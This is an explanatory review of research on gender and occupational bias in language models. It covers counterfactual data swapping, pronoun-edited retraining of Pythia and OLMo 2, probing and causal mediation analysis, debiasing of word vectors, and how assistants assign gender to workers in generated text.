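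Adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence can strengthen the association between "executive" and "he" if the swaps skip pronouns that refer to named people. Suppose that 80% of the "he" and "she" pronouns near "executive" are "he", and that all of them refer to named people. Their sentences are duplicated unchanged, so the share stays at 80%. If "he" makes up 60% of these pronouns in the whole corpus before the swaps, the PMI of "executive" with "he" is 0.98 higher than with "she". If the swaps make "he" and "she" equally common in the rest of the corpus, the difference rises to 1.39.

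### Swapping names as well

Hall Maudslay and colleagues responded by swapping names too. They paired the 2,500 most common male first names in American social security records with the 2,500 most common female ones. The names in a pair have to be similarly common. If "James" became "Sybil", a rare name would appear in all the contexts where the text used to mention James, and could itself become a sign of masculinity. The names also have to be about equally specific to one gender, which rules out pairing "John" with "Taylor".

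*Counterfactual data substitution* changes documents in place instead of adding copies. A program swaps all the gendered words and names in a document with a probability of one half, and otherwise leaves the document unchanged. This keeps the corpus the same size and avoids odd statistics, such as nearly every word appearing an even number of times.

The table shows WEAT effect sizes for word2vec vectors trained on news articles and on Wikipedia. Positive numbers mean that mathematics or science words are closer to male words than arts words are.

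| Method | News: maths / science | Wikipedia: maths / science |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.32 / 1.50 | 1.64 / 1.51 |
| Copies, swapping all listed words | 0.67 / 1.05 | 1.58 / 1.66 |
| Copies, with grammar rules and the exception for names | 1.16 / 1.46 | 1.52 / 1.57 |
| Substitution, swapping names | −0.19 / 0.48 | 1.05 / 1.37 |

Swapping names worked much better than the other methods on the news articles, but a large bias remained on Wikipedia. This is surprising because if every sign of gender had an even chance of being swapped, male and female words should have nearly the same neighbours. One possible reason is that Wikipedia has many names from outside the United States that the list of names to swap would miss.

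Indirect associations were also hard to remove. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the words with the strongest gender associations in the original Wikipedia vectors and trained a classifier to tell the male ones from the female ones. After the swaps, the classifier was still right 88.9% of the time. Some of the remaining associations may be harmless, since "engineer" and "car" would probably be close together even if neither had anything to do with gender.

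### Changing pronouns at the end of pretraining

The Pythia models made a similar experiment possible with transformers. The research group EleutherAI, which developed them, published the training text, its exact order and many *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can therefore return to a checkpoint, change the remaining text and redo the rest of the training.

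Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% with the same change. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the text.

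The models were tested on adapted versions of WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. Each question in the WinoBias version is whether "him" or "her" could replace a job title in a sentence. The score is the percentage of answers that match the stereotype, so 50% means no bias.

On WinoBias, the stereotyping score fell in all four model sizes, and in both versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the other one. On CrowS-Pairs, stereotyping also fell in every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models' accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage didn't drop much.

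Because only the pronouns changed, the result is strong evidence that pronouns affect what a transformer associates with men and women. It is weaker evidence about occupations, because the edit replaced every "he" but never replaced "she". A model that learned to always answer "her" would score about 50% on WinoBias, assuming that half the stereotypical answers are "her". It would seem unbiased without having learned anything new about particular jobs. But the largest model scored below 50%, which always answering "her" can't easily explain, so something more seems to have happened in that model.

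Biderman and colleagues suggest that the larger models responded more because they are better at learning relationships between words. But they use similar reasoning to explain why larger models showed less stereotyping on WinoBias and more on CrowS-Pairs. They also leave open whether the fluctuations in the CrowS-Pairs scores during training were real or came from an unreliable test.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by counting words in the whole corpus. If 70% of the pronouns near "scientist" are "he", removing "he" from the last 7% of the text only lowers the overall share to 65%. A model that weighted all its training text equally would still predict "he" much more often. The reversal suggests that text from late in training matters much more. When the text is well mixed, this makes little difference, because the last part has the same skew as the rest. But if developers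 change the mix of text late in training, counts from the whole corpus could be a poor guide to the finished model.

### Editing text about particular jobs

A later experiment edited the pronouns in both directions. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a general recipe:

1. Choose test questions on which a checkpoint shows the behaviour of interest.
2. In the text just before that checkpoint, find documents that might have caused the behaviour.
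3. Edit those documents, return to the previous checkpoint and repeat that part of the training.

The experiments used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The gender experiments started with pairs of WinoBias sentences where the model was right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one. The next step was to find documents that mention the relevant jobs. One experiment changed male pronouns to female ones in documents about mostly male jobs, and another changed female pronouns to male ones in documents about mostly female jobs.

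| Model | Jobs | Sentence pairs tested | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Mostly male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Mostly female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Mostly male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Mostly female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in all four cases. The smaller model had more bias at first and changed more.

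A general shift toward "she" can't explain these results, because the gap for mostly female jobs shrank when the text contained more male pronouns. The results are therefore better evidence than the Pythia experiment that pronoun counts affect associations with jobs, though the numbers of sentences are small, especially for the larger model.

Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times and compared it with repeated runs on the original text. The repeats were necessary because results varied even between runs with the same starting point and the same text in the same order. They attribute this variation to spreading the work over many processors.

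The edits changed every relevant pronoun in a document, including those that referred to someone other than the worker. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model learns more from "the plumber finished her work" than from "the plumber fixed her sink".

### Co-occurrence and facts

Nadkarni and colleagues used the same method to study how models learn facts, for example that Paris is the capital of France. They chose facts that a model had just learned, then replaced the documents in the preceding training text that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact. After retraining, the models got fewer of these facts right, while their accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Adding such documents earlier made the models learn facts sooner.

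These results support the correlations Merullo and colleagues found between co-occurrence and factual relations. But even without the co-occurrences, accuracy was 31 to 67 percentage points higher than it would be from always guessing the most common answer. The models may have learned part of each fact from earlier text, or pieced it together from several documents.

Accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned the subject or the object. These made up 17% to 44% of all documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for documents in which the two co-occurred. This larger replacement also made the names much rarer, so the experiment no longer isolates the effect of two words appearing together.

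Co-occurrence is also a crude sign that a document states a fact. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 read a sample of the matching documents, and only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question.

### Balancing the text from the start

The Pythia and OLMo 2 experiments changed only part of the training. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models similar to BERT from scratch on about 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child has encountered by age 13. One training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

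One experiment added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. A control model was trained on a corpus with the same number of random duplicate sentences added instead. Both models learned some aspects of language more slowly, but only the swapped copies clearly reduced bias. Repeated runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

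Toxic text mattered as well as the skew between male and female words. Removing toxic and hateful sentences, about 3% of the corpus, reduced bias significantly, and removing the same number of other sentences had a smaller effect. The bias score averaged results from CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, so it covers many stereotypes besides gender and is weak evidence about specific occupations.

### Is it worth correcting the text?

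The best argument for correcting the training text is that it changes what the model learns. Trhlik and colleagues argue that adjusting a finished model often hides a bias from simple tests without removing it. Small edits to the text can also be enough, since changing less than 1% of the tokens reduced the bias in the OLMo 2 experiments.

It is less clear whether the benefits would last. The OLMo 2 edits came early in pretraining, and Nadkarni and colleagues didn't continue training to the end to see whether the effect survived. If recent text matters most, as the Pythia results suggest, later unedited text could undo an early correction. The Pythia edits came at the end, but post-training can shift the associations again. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* found that Olmo 3's assumptions skewed towards women compared with the American workforce, except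 in heavily male jobs. A correction that looks right in the base model might therefore be too strong after post-training.

Another obstacle is the amount of work, since developers would have to edit trillions of tokens before training. It takes less work to continue pretraining a finished model on a smaller balanced corpus, as *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) does with news sentences about 60 occupations.

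Swapping can also make the text false. If the list of names paired "Marie" with "Thomas", a biography of Marie Curie could become one of a man called Thomas Curie. Replacing every "he" with "she", as in the Pythia experiment, gives the wrong pronoun to every man in the text. A model trained on such text might know less about real people or about how many roofers are women. The tests of general ability in these experiments, such as predicting the last word of a passage, probably wouldn't detect this. Editing only sentences about unnamed people would avoid most of the errors but keep the skew from biographies.

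All the swaps are also limited to two genders. They can make "he" and "she" equally common near "engineer", but they do nothing for people who use "they", as Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge.

These experiments also used narrow tests, which either had a model choose between pronouns or sentences or measured its vectors. None of them covered stories or hiring decisions. The experiments didn't vary the skew in small steps either, so they show that pronoun counts affect associations, but not whether a text with 70% "he" produces a model that chooses "he" 70% of the time.

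### Larger models and countries

The largest model in any of these experiments has about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have today. A search found no larger retraining experiment from 2026. The effect of the Pythia edits grew with model size, but four models from one family are too few to predict the effect in a much larger model.

The search also found no experiment that changed how often a country's name appears with words like "war" or "poverty" and then retrained the model. The gender experiments make it plausible that such counts matter for countries, but they don't test this directly, and a country's name, unlike "he" or "she", may be rare in the text.

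An experiment on country stereotypes would be harder to design than one on gender. Swapping "he" and "she" usually leaves a believable sentence, but swapping "Norway" and "Sudan" in a news report makes the report false. Researchers could avoid this by adding text about invented countries to a corpus. They could then vary separately how often each name appears and how often it appears with "war", as in the example of countries A and B.

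Even an invented country's name can have associations from its sound, so researchers would need to assign the names at random and repeat the training with different assignments. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) asked existing models to rate invented countries. Alibaba's Qwen preferred the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and rated the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while a model from the French company Mistral rated "Bretherland" highest.

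## Associations inside the model that its answers may not show

An assistant may answer that it can't tell whether a nurse is a man or a woman, yet represent "nurse" much like words for women. Researchers look for such associations in the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text.

### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

Researchers often look for gender in a model's activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier that receives only the activation vectors. If the probe can distinguish female words from male ones, including words it wasn't trained on, the vectors must contain information about gender.

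But the model may not use this information. A probe might also learn to tell long words from short ones, but that wouldn't show that word length affects which pronoun the model writes next.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can remove the information, replace the activations with ones from another sentence, or add a vector that shifts them in a chosen direction, which is called *steering*. These interventions give better evidence than a probe, but they can also mislead. Strong steering can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, so a change in the output doesn't necessarily mean that the model normally uses the information that way.

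### How gender information forms during training

*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed record of how a model acquires gender associations. The researchers trained a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They went through the text 40 times and saved copies of the model along the way. They trained probes on the model's word vectors for 82 pairs such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter".

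A probe that received the whole vector was right about 85% of the time after one pass through the text and about 93% after three. About 30% of the way through the first pass, one of the numbers in each vector became the main place where the model stored gender, and the information became increasingly concentrated there. A probe that used only this number did no better than chance at first, but was right about 90% of the time after four passes. A probe that used all the other numbers became less accurate, and fell behind the single-number probe during the second pass.

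The single number mainly separated female words from all others, while the information identifying male words was spread over the rest of the vector. Van der Wal and colleagues relate this to earlier work in which a model treated male as the default and predicted a female word only after explicit evidence for one.

The researchers also had the training text, so they could compare the bias of 54 occupations with word counts at each stage of training. Early in the first pass, the only useful predictor of an occupation's bias was how often the word appeared. Frequency then became less important. By about halfway through the first pass, the difference between a word's PMI with male and female words predicted its bias better than its PMI with either gender alone. The correlation between the occupations' bias and American labour statistics rose to about 0.4 and stayed there.

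"Nurse" appears 783 times in the text and "receptionist" 66 times. The model formed strong female associations for both words, but the one for "nurse" formed earlier. Perhaps frequency affects how soon an association forms, and skew affects its direction. This example can't separate the two effects, because "nurse" also has a higher PMI with female words.

Van der Wal and colleagues expect that large models are long past the early stages of learning gender associations, because gendered words are so common. Even a large model may still be at an early stage for less common words. If so, its associations with rarely named countries could depend more on how often the text mentions them. Merullo and colleagues found something similar for factual relations, which needed a certain number of co-occurrences.

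How strongly a model associates a job with men or women can still change considerably late in training. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) studied BERT and the similar RoBERTa, models that fill in blanks. For 923 occupations, the researchers divided the probability of "he" by that of "she" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". These ratios kept changing after the models had largely stopped getting better at prediction. Over the second half of RoBERTa's training, the standard deviation of a job's ratio was between 21% and 95% of its average.

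The results also depended on chance. Across five runs of BERT on the same text with different random starting points, the scores for individual jobs had a correlation of only about 0.6. This limits how well any word count could predict the scores from a single run. If the chance differences between runs are independent, even a perfect summary of the text could correlate with those scores at no more than about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6).

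Tang and Jiang found almost no correlation between how common a job is and how much its ratio fluctuated. This doesn't contradict the LSTM results, because it concerns the stability of a bias, not its strength or direction. The test is also rough, because the frequencies came from Google's counts for books published between 1700 and 2000, not the books BERT was trained on, and the study didn't count how often the jobs appear with "he" or "she".

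### Tracing "The nurse said that" through GPT-2

GPT-2 tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". It predicts the pronoun at the word "that", which has no gender, so the gender information must come from "nurse" or "doctor". In a transformer, components called *attention heads* move information from earlier words to later ones. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

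In 2020, Vig and colleagues introduced a way to find the components responsible, called *causal mediation analysis*. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, describe it as follows:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that". Divide the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, "he", by the probability of the stereotypical one, "she".
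2. Run the model on "The man said that" and save the output of one attention head.
3. Run the model on the nurse sentence again, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
4. Calculate the ratio again. The head's *indirect effect* is the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, averaged over many sentences.

Suppose the model first gives "he" a probability of 0.10 and "she" 0.40, a ratio of 0.25. Replacing one head's output changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.30, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio has doubled, so the effect is 1. A head that plays no part in the choice of pronoun would have an effect of 0.

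Chintam and colleagues applied this to 5,083 sentences about 299 occupations and compared it with two other searches. One, *automated circuit discovery*, cuts connections between components and keeps those that affect the pronoun. The other, their own method, learns which heads to replace to change the pronoun as much as possible and everything else as little as possible. Five heads appeared in the results of all three searches.

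Most of these heads were in the later layers. Vig and colleagues had found the important heads in the middle layers, but they mainly used sentences from coreference tests such as WinoBias. The location therefore seems to depend on the test sentences, and there may be no single place in the network that produces gender bias.

Because "man" is male by definition, the heads the method identifies may carry information about gender in general, which a model needs to write "he" after "the man", rather than a stereotype about nurses.

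If these heads cause the bias, retraining only them should reduce it. Chintam and colleagues retrained different parts of GPT-2 on sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The table shows the percentage improvement in three bias scores and the rise in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | "The nurse said that" and similar | Rise in perplexity |
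|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 44.2 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 17.0 |
| Ten heads from causal mediation | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 16.6 |
| Ten heads from their own method | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 17.5 |

The selected heads did clearly better than random ones on CrowS-Pairs but not on WinoBias, so they seem to matter for some forms of gender bias and not others. The study didn't compare the heads with counts from GPT-2's training text, so it shows where in the network an association has its effect but not which words the model learned it from.

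### Removing the gender direction

One could also try to delete gender from the vectors altogether. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this in 2016 for word vectors such as word2vec, where pairs like "man" and "woman" tend to differ in the same way because their neighbouring words do. They took the differences between the words in ten such pairs, found the line that fits these differences best, and removed each word's position along it:

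new vector = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector, g is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, and w · g is their inner product. The new vector's inner product with g is zero, so "nurse" is on neither the male nor the female side.

Two results from 2019 seemed to conflict on how well this method works. Gonen and Goldberg showed that one could still group the words by gender after the removal. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, removal is as good as training on text without the bias.

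The proof assumes, as their formula for an occupation's position does, that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly and that each word's neighbour vector is a constant multiple of its main vector. A word is defined as unbiased with respect to "he" and "she" if its table entries for the two are equal. After removal, the vector for "nurse" has an inner product of zero with the difference between "he" and "she". Its inner products with the neighbour vectors of "he" and "she" are therefore equal, and these inner products are the table entries. So the new vector is what training would have produced if "nurse" had been equally associated with "he" and "she" in the text.

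This guarantee covers only the pairs of words used to define what is removed. "Policeman" and "policewoman" may differ in ways that "man" and "woman" don't, so a word could still be closer to one of them. The guarantee also requires removing the difference for every pair in the list, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the line that best fits those differences. It fails if all the vectors are first rescaled to the same length, because the lengths contain information about the counts.

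The two results are compatible, as an invented example shows. In the example, each word has two numbers: its position on the gender direction and a score for how often it appears near words about care.

| Word | Gender, before → after | Care, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.8 → 0 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Nanny | −0.9 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Engineer | 0.7 → 0 | −0.8 → −0.8 |
| Mechanic | 0.8 → 0 | −0.9 → −0.9 |

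After the removal, all four words are equally associated with "he" and "she", as the proof requires. But "nurse" is still close to "nanny", and "engineer" to "mechanic", so a program that groups similar words will recover the original male and female groups. The proof is about how strongly a word is associated with particular gender words, while Gonen and Goldberg looked at how similar the stereotyped words are to each other.

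Hall Maudslay and colleagues found the same problem after swapping genders in the training text. This problem matters because a program that learns to reject applicants who resemble nurses could still disadvantage women.

Removing gender from every word would also erase the difference between "king" and "queen", so someone has to decide which words should keep their gender.

Van der Wal and colleagues removed gender information from their LSTM in several rounds, using a new probe each time to find what was left. They measured bias by comparing the network's final activations for sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with those for the same sentence about a man or a woman. Three rounds reduced the bias with little loss of prediction accuracy, but further rounds lowered accuracy more. Removal worked much better at the end of training than after the first pass through the training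 data, probably because the gender information had become more concentrated by then.

This intervention shows that gender in the word vectors affects later stages of processing. It is weaker evidence about what the model writes, because the measure was a similarity between vectors.

In the word vectors, the first round of removal greatly reduced the bias of female-associated jobs but increased that of male-associated ones. In the test sentences, it reduced the male bias more than the female bias. Van der Wal and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. The result suggests that partial removal could leave a model with a different bias instead of a smaller one.

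### How names and occupations affect each other

In a transformer, the vector for a word changes with its context, so mentioning a person's job could change how the model represents the gender of their name. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, using four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, including a version of OLMo 7B. They found a gender direction in each model from nine pairs of words, such as "he" and "she", in thousands of Wikipedia sentences, then measured where 470 first names fell along it.

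To check the direction, the researchers trained classifiers to predict a name's usual gender from its position along that direction alone. The classifiers were 65% to 81% accurate, roughly the same as with the whole vector. With a random direction, accuracy was 47% to 59%. The names' positions also correlated strongly with the share of women among Americans with each name.

They then gave the models sentences in which a person with a certain name has a certain job, and asked whether the person is male or female. Jobs held mostly by women, such as nurse, moved the name toward the female side and made the answer "female" more likely. Jobs held mostly by men had the opposite effect. In every model except OLMo, the job had much less effect on names that are nearly always male or female than on ambiguous ones, so it seems to matter most when the name gives little information.

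Names also affect which occupations the models predict. The study gave the models biographies without gendered pronouns, inserted each of the 470 names in turn, and asked for the person's job. Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors more often when they had men's names and dietitians more often when they had women's names. One biography describes someone in food service who runs a nutrition coaching practice. The model answered "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie and "personal trainer" when it was Hunter.

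Because only the name changed, the name must have caused the different answer. It is less certain that the gender direction was responsible, since An and colleagues didn't alter the activations. For each occupation, they correlated accuracy with the share of women among people with the name, and the probability of the right job with the name's position on the gender direction. Across occupations, these two correlations were themselves correlated, at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. The one based on the gender direction missed some biases, such as those for nurses and journalists, and wrongly indicated others, such as those for physicians and accountants. An and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet a reliable way to detect bias.

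The study compared the models with official name statistics and the share of women in a collection of online biographies, not with counts from the training text. Researchers could use OLMo's public training text to check whether a name's position corresponds to how often the name appears with "he" and "she".

### A hidden estimate of expertise

A stereotype about work could also affect how competent a model takes someone to be. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three post-trained models: Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B from Google, and Llama-3-8B from Meta. They built an *expertise vector* for each model:

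1. Write a set of sentences from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another from novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic".
2. Run the model on each sentence and average the activations over its tokens.
3. Average the results within each set, and subtract the novice average from the expert average.

They scored each new prompt by measuring how far the activations at its last token lie in the direction of this vector. Each prompt was a work question followed by a statement about the user, for example that she is a woman and a developer. The prompts covered 20 occupations, with 100 questions for each.

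The score matched expectations in some checks. It was higher for adults than for children, and usually higher for people who work in the relevant field. Adding the vector to the models' activations made the language of their answers more complex, and subtracting it made the language simpler, as measured by two standard reading-level formulas.

Fuentes and Mueller also used the vector in a hiring task with 111 résumés for an IT job. Each résumé had four versions of the applicant's name to indicate gender and race. The table shows how often the models answered that the applicant should be hired.

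| Model | Vector added | No change | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The expertise vector can affect hiring, although adding it made no difference in Gemma-2-9B. It is less certain that the vector normally does so. In Llama, the rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones. A vector for collaboration, built in the same way, also raised Llama's hiring rate, to 100%, and most of the vectors for work-related qualities were similar to each other. The expertise vector may therefore represent something broader, such as a generally favourable impression of the applicant.

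The paper's main claim is that gender, race and income affect the expertise score even where the answers show no difference. The evidence that income affects the score is fairly good, but income also affected the answers. Users who said they had a low income generally got answers at a lower reading level, a gap that appeared only after post-training.

The evidence for gender and race is weaker, and the paper seems inconsistent about it. According to the text, the expertise score responds to both, while the reading level mostly doesn't. But the caption of the results figure reads, "We do not observe significant differences between gender and race demographics." The caption doesn't specify which measure it means, and it would agree with the text if it refers only to reading level.

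The hiring results can't be read this way. The main text says that internal signals differed between groups, but the appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores or hiring rates. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the four groups' average expertise scores ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3.

Some of the differences in the question task also go against the usual stereotypes. In Gemma-2-9B, Black and Hispanic women had higher expertise scores than other groups, and white men had considerably lower scores. Results for men and women varied a good deal by occupation and model. It therefore seems too early to conclude that these models contain a hidden association between women and lower competence. The differences may well come from pretraining, since post-training left the order of the groups mostly unchanged, but Fuentes and Mueller didn't compare the scores with word counts.

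### Indirect tests of assistants

Outside researchers can't see the activations of most commercial assistants. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore adapted the Implicit Association Test, which also inspired WEAT, to use only a model's answers. They tested eight assistants, including GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

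The model gets a list of words and has to write one of two names or group words after each of them. In one example, GPT-4 assigned "boy" or "girl" to 14 school subjects. It gave "boy" to five of the seven sciences and "girl" to five of the seven humanities and arts subjects. The score is

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

where 1 is a completely stereotypical answer and 0 is no bias. On average, the assistants gave stereotypical answers for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Yet GPT-4 had seemed almost unbiased on standard tests. When a question about people didn't contain enough information to answer it, for instance, the model said so 98% of the time.

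A second test measured bias in GPT-4's decisions. The model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The bias was smaller when the model considered only one person and answered yes or no.

These tests measure output, so "implicit" means that the question is indirect, not that anyone has found a stereotype in the network. They also force a choice between two groups. A model could match "girl" with "literature" because it interprets the task as matching commonly associated words, without relying on that association when it gives advice.

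Bai and colleagues addressed this by checking whether the associations predict decisions. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make them less realistic.

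Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, ran another version of the Implicit Association Test on models that reason step by step before answering. They measured the length of a model's reasoning instead of a person's reaction time. They instructed models to always categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, or the reverse, and then to categorise a name such as "Steve". The instruction determines the right answer, so a bias can show only in the number of reasoning tokens.

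In four of the five models, the reasoning was longer when the instruction went against the stereotype, both for gender and career and for gender and science. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average across the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite for gender and race, with longer reasoning for the stereotypical instruction. It named the test ("IAT") in about 16% of its reasoning and discussed bias far more often than the other models. But Lee and Lai found that this didn't explain the difference, since Claude mentioned the test more often when the instruction went against the stereotype.

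All five models also reasoned for longer when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice. Models may need more tokens to follow any instruction that conflicts with common patterns in text. This would fit an explanation based on word frequencies, but neither Lee and Lai nor Bai and colleagues counted words in the training text.

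It is also unclear whether reasoning makes the answers less stereotypical. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word test with and without reasoning, and concluded that reasoning reduces the bias only in some cases. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found no significant reduction across ten models. It also found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks.

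## What models write about workers

A model's internal associations matter to its users mainly when they affect the text it writes. The most direct test is to have a model write about workers without specifying their gender, then count how many of them it makes women. Early models mostly wrote about men. Many of the assistants tested since about 2024 write mostly about women, but the jobs with the highest and lowest shares of women are still much the same.

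### From mostly men to mostly women

OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020 with openings such as "The detective was a". For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. Putting "competent" before the occupation shifted the balance further toward male words.

In 2023, Kotek, Dockum and Sun tested four newer models with sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The sentence doesn't make clear who was late, but the models often matched the pronoun to a worker based on gender stereotypes.

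In a more open test, Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a story opening that gave the full name of a main character with a certain job. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. A program then inferred the characters' gender from their names, with 98.8% accuracy on 3,000 stories that the researchers labelled by hand.

Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. In 35 of the occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, while men reached 80% in only five. By contrast, 82% of the stories written by GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019, had a male protagonist. Chen, Zhan and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

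*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in biographies and character sketches for 63 occupations. In most of the occupations, women outnumbered men and had a larger share than in the American workforce. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B wrote about women more often than the older GPT-3.5 did. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports a slight male majority in GPT-3.5's stories about workers, with female protagonists in 172 of 360, so that model may have been close to the point where the majority changed from male to female.

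The shift is less uniform in pronouns. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had 22 models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", using 80 jobs, half of them mostly male and half mostly female. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Llama 4 and two older open models also used "she" more often than "he", while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral used the two fairly equally. "They" rarely exceeded 10%, and no model used a newer pronoun such as "xe" unless the prompt did.

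Some of this preference for "she" has nothing to do with jobs. Llama 4 wrote "she" 86% of the time after sentences about a friend's personality, hobbies and favourite colours, whereas older models defaulted to "he". A model can also use "she" and "he" equally often and still follow stereotypes, for example by writing "she" for all 40 mostly female jobs and "he" for all 40 mostly male ones.

### More women, in the same order

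Chen, Zhan and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in each model's stories, to separate differences between jobs from the overall share of women. They compared these rankings with two others, one based on American labour statistics and one on a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed.

Their measure, *Kendall's tau*, compares how two rankings order each pair of occupations. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For example, a value of 0.74 means 87% of pairs are in the same order, ignoring ties.

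| Model | Agreement with people's ratings | Agreement with labour statistics | Men's share compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.66 | −14 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.64 | −20 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.54 | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 | −19 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.34 | −18 points |

All ten models wrote about too few men, but they kept much of the familiar order of occupations by gender. They also agreed better with people's ratings than with the workforce, which Chen, Zhan and colleagues take as evidence that models reproduce stereotypes more than facts. That would fit the explanation that models learn stereotypes from text, since writers' beliefs affect what they write. But the gap is small for some models, and the labour statistics use broader categories than the ratings, which alone could lower the models' agreement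 with the workforce. For example, the statistics combine writers and authors, while people in the 2003 study rated the two separately.

Models also describe female and male workers in different words. Mickel and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. Generate texts about a job without mentioning gender, and sort them by the pronouns and titles that the model chose.
2. Find the words that are significantly more common in the texts about women or in those about men.
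3. Check whether these words resemble the ones that the model uses when the prompt asks for a woman or a man.

For every model and occupation with enough data, texts written without a stated gender resembled those with one. Words related to empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration and diversity were more typical of texts about women across many jobs, and words related to sport were more typical of texts about men. For engineers, GPT-4o-mini's distinctive words included "empowered" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men. This resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, even though the newer model wrote about more women.

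Increasing the number of women a model writes about therefore doesn't remove the associations that come with the word "she". If a model has learned that "she" makes "empathy" more likely, it will describe more engineers as empathetic when it writes about more female engineers. However, Mickel and colleagues didn't count these words in any training text, so it's unclear where the association comes from.

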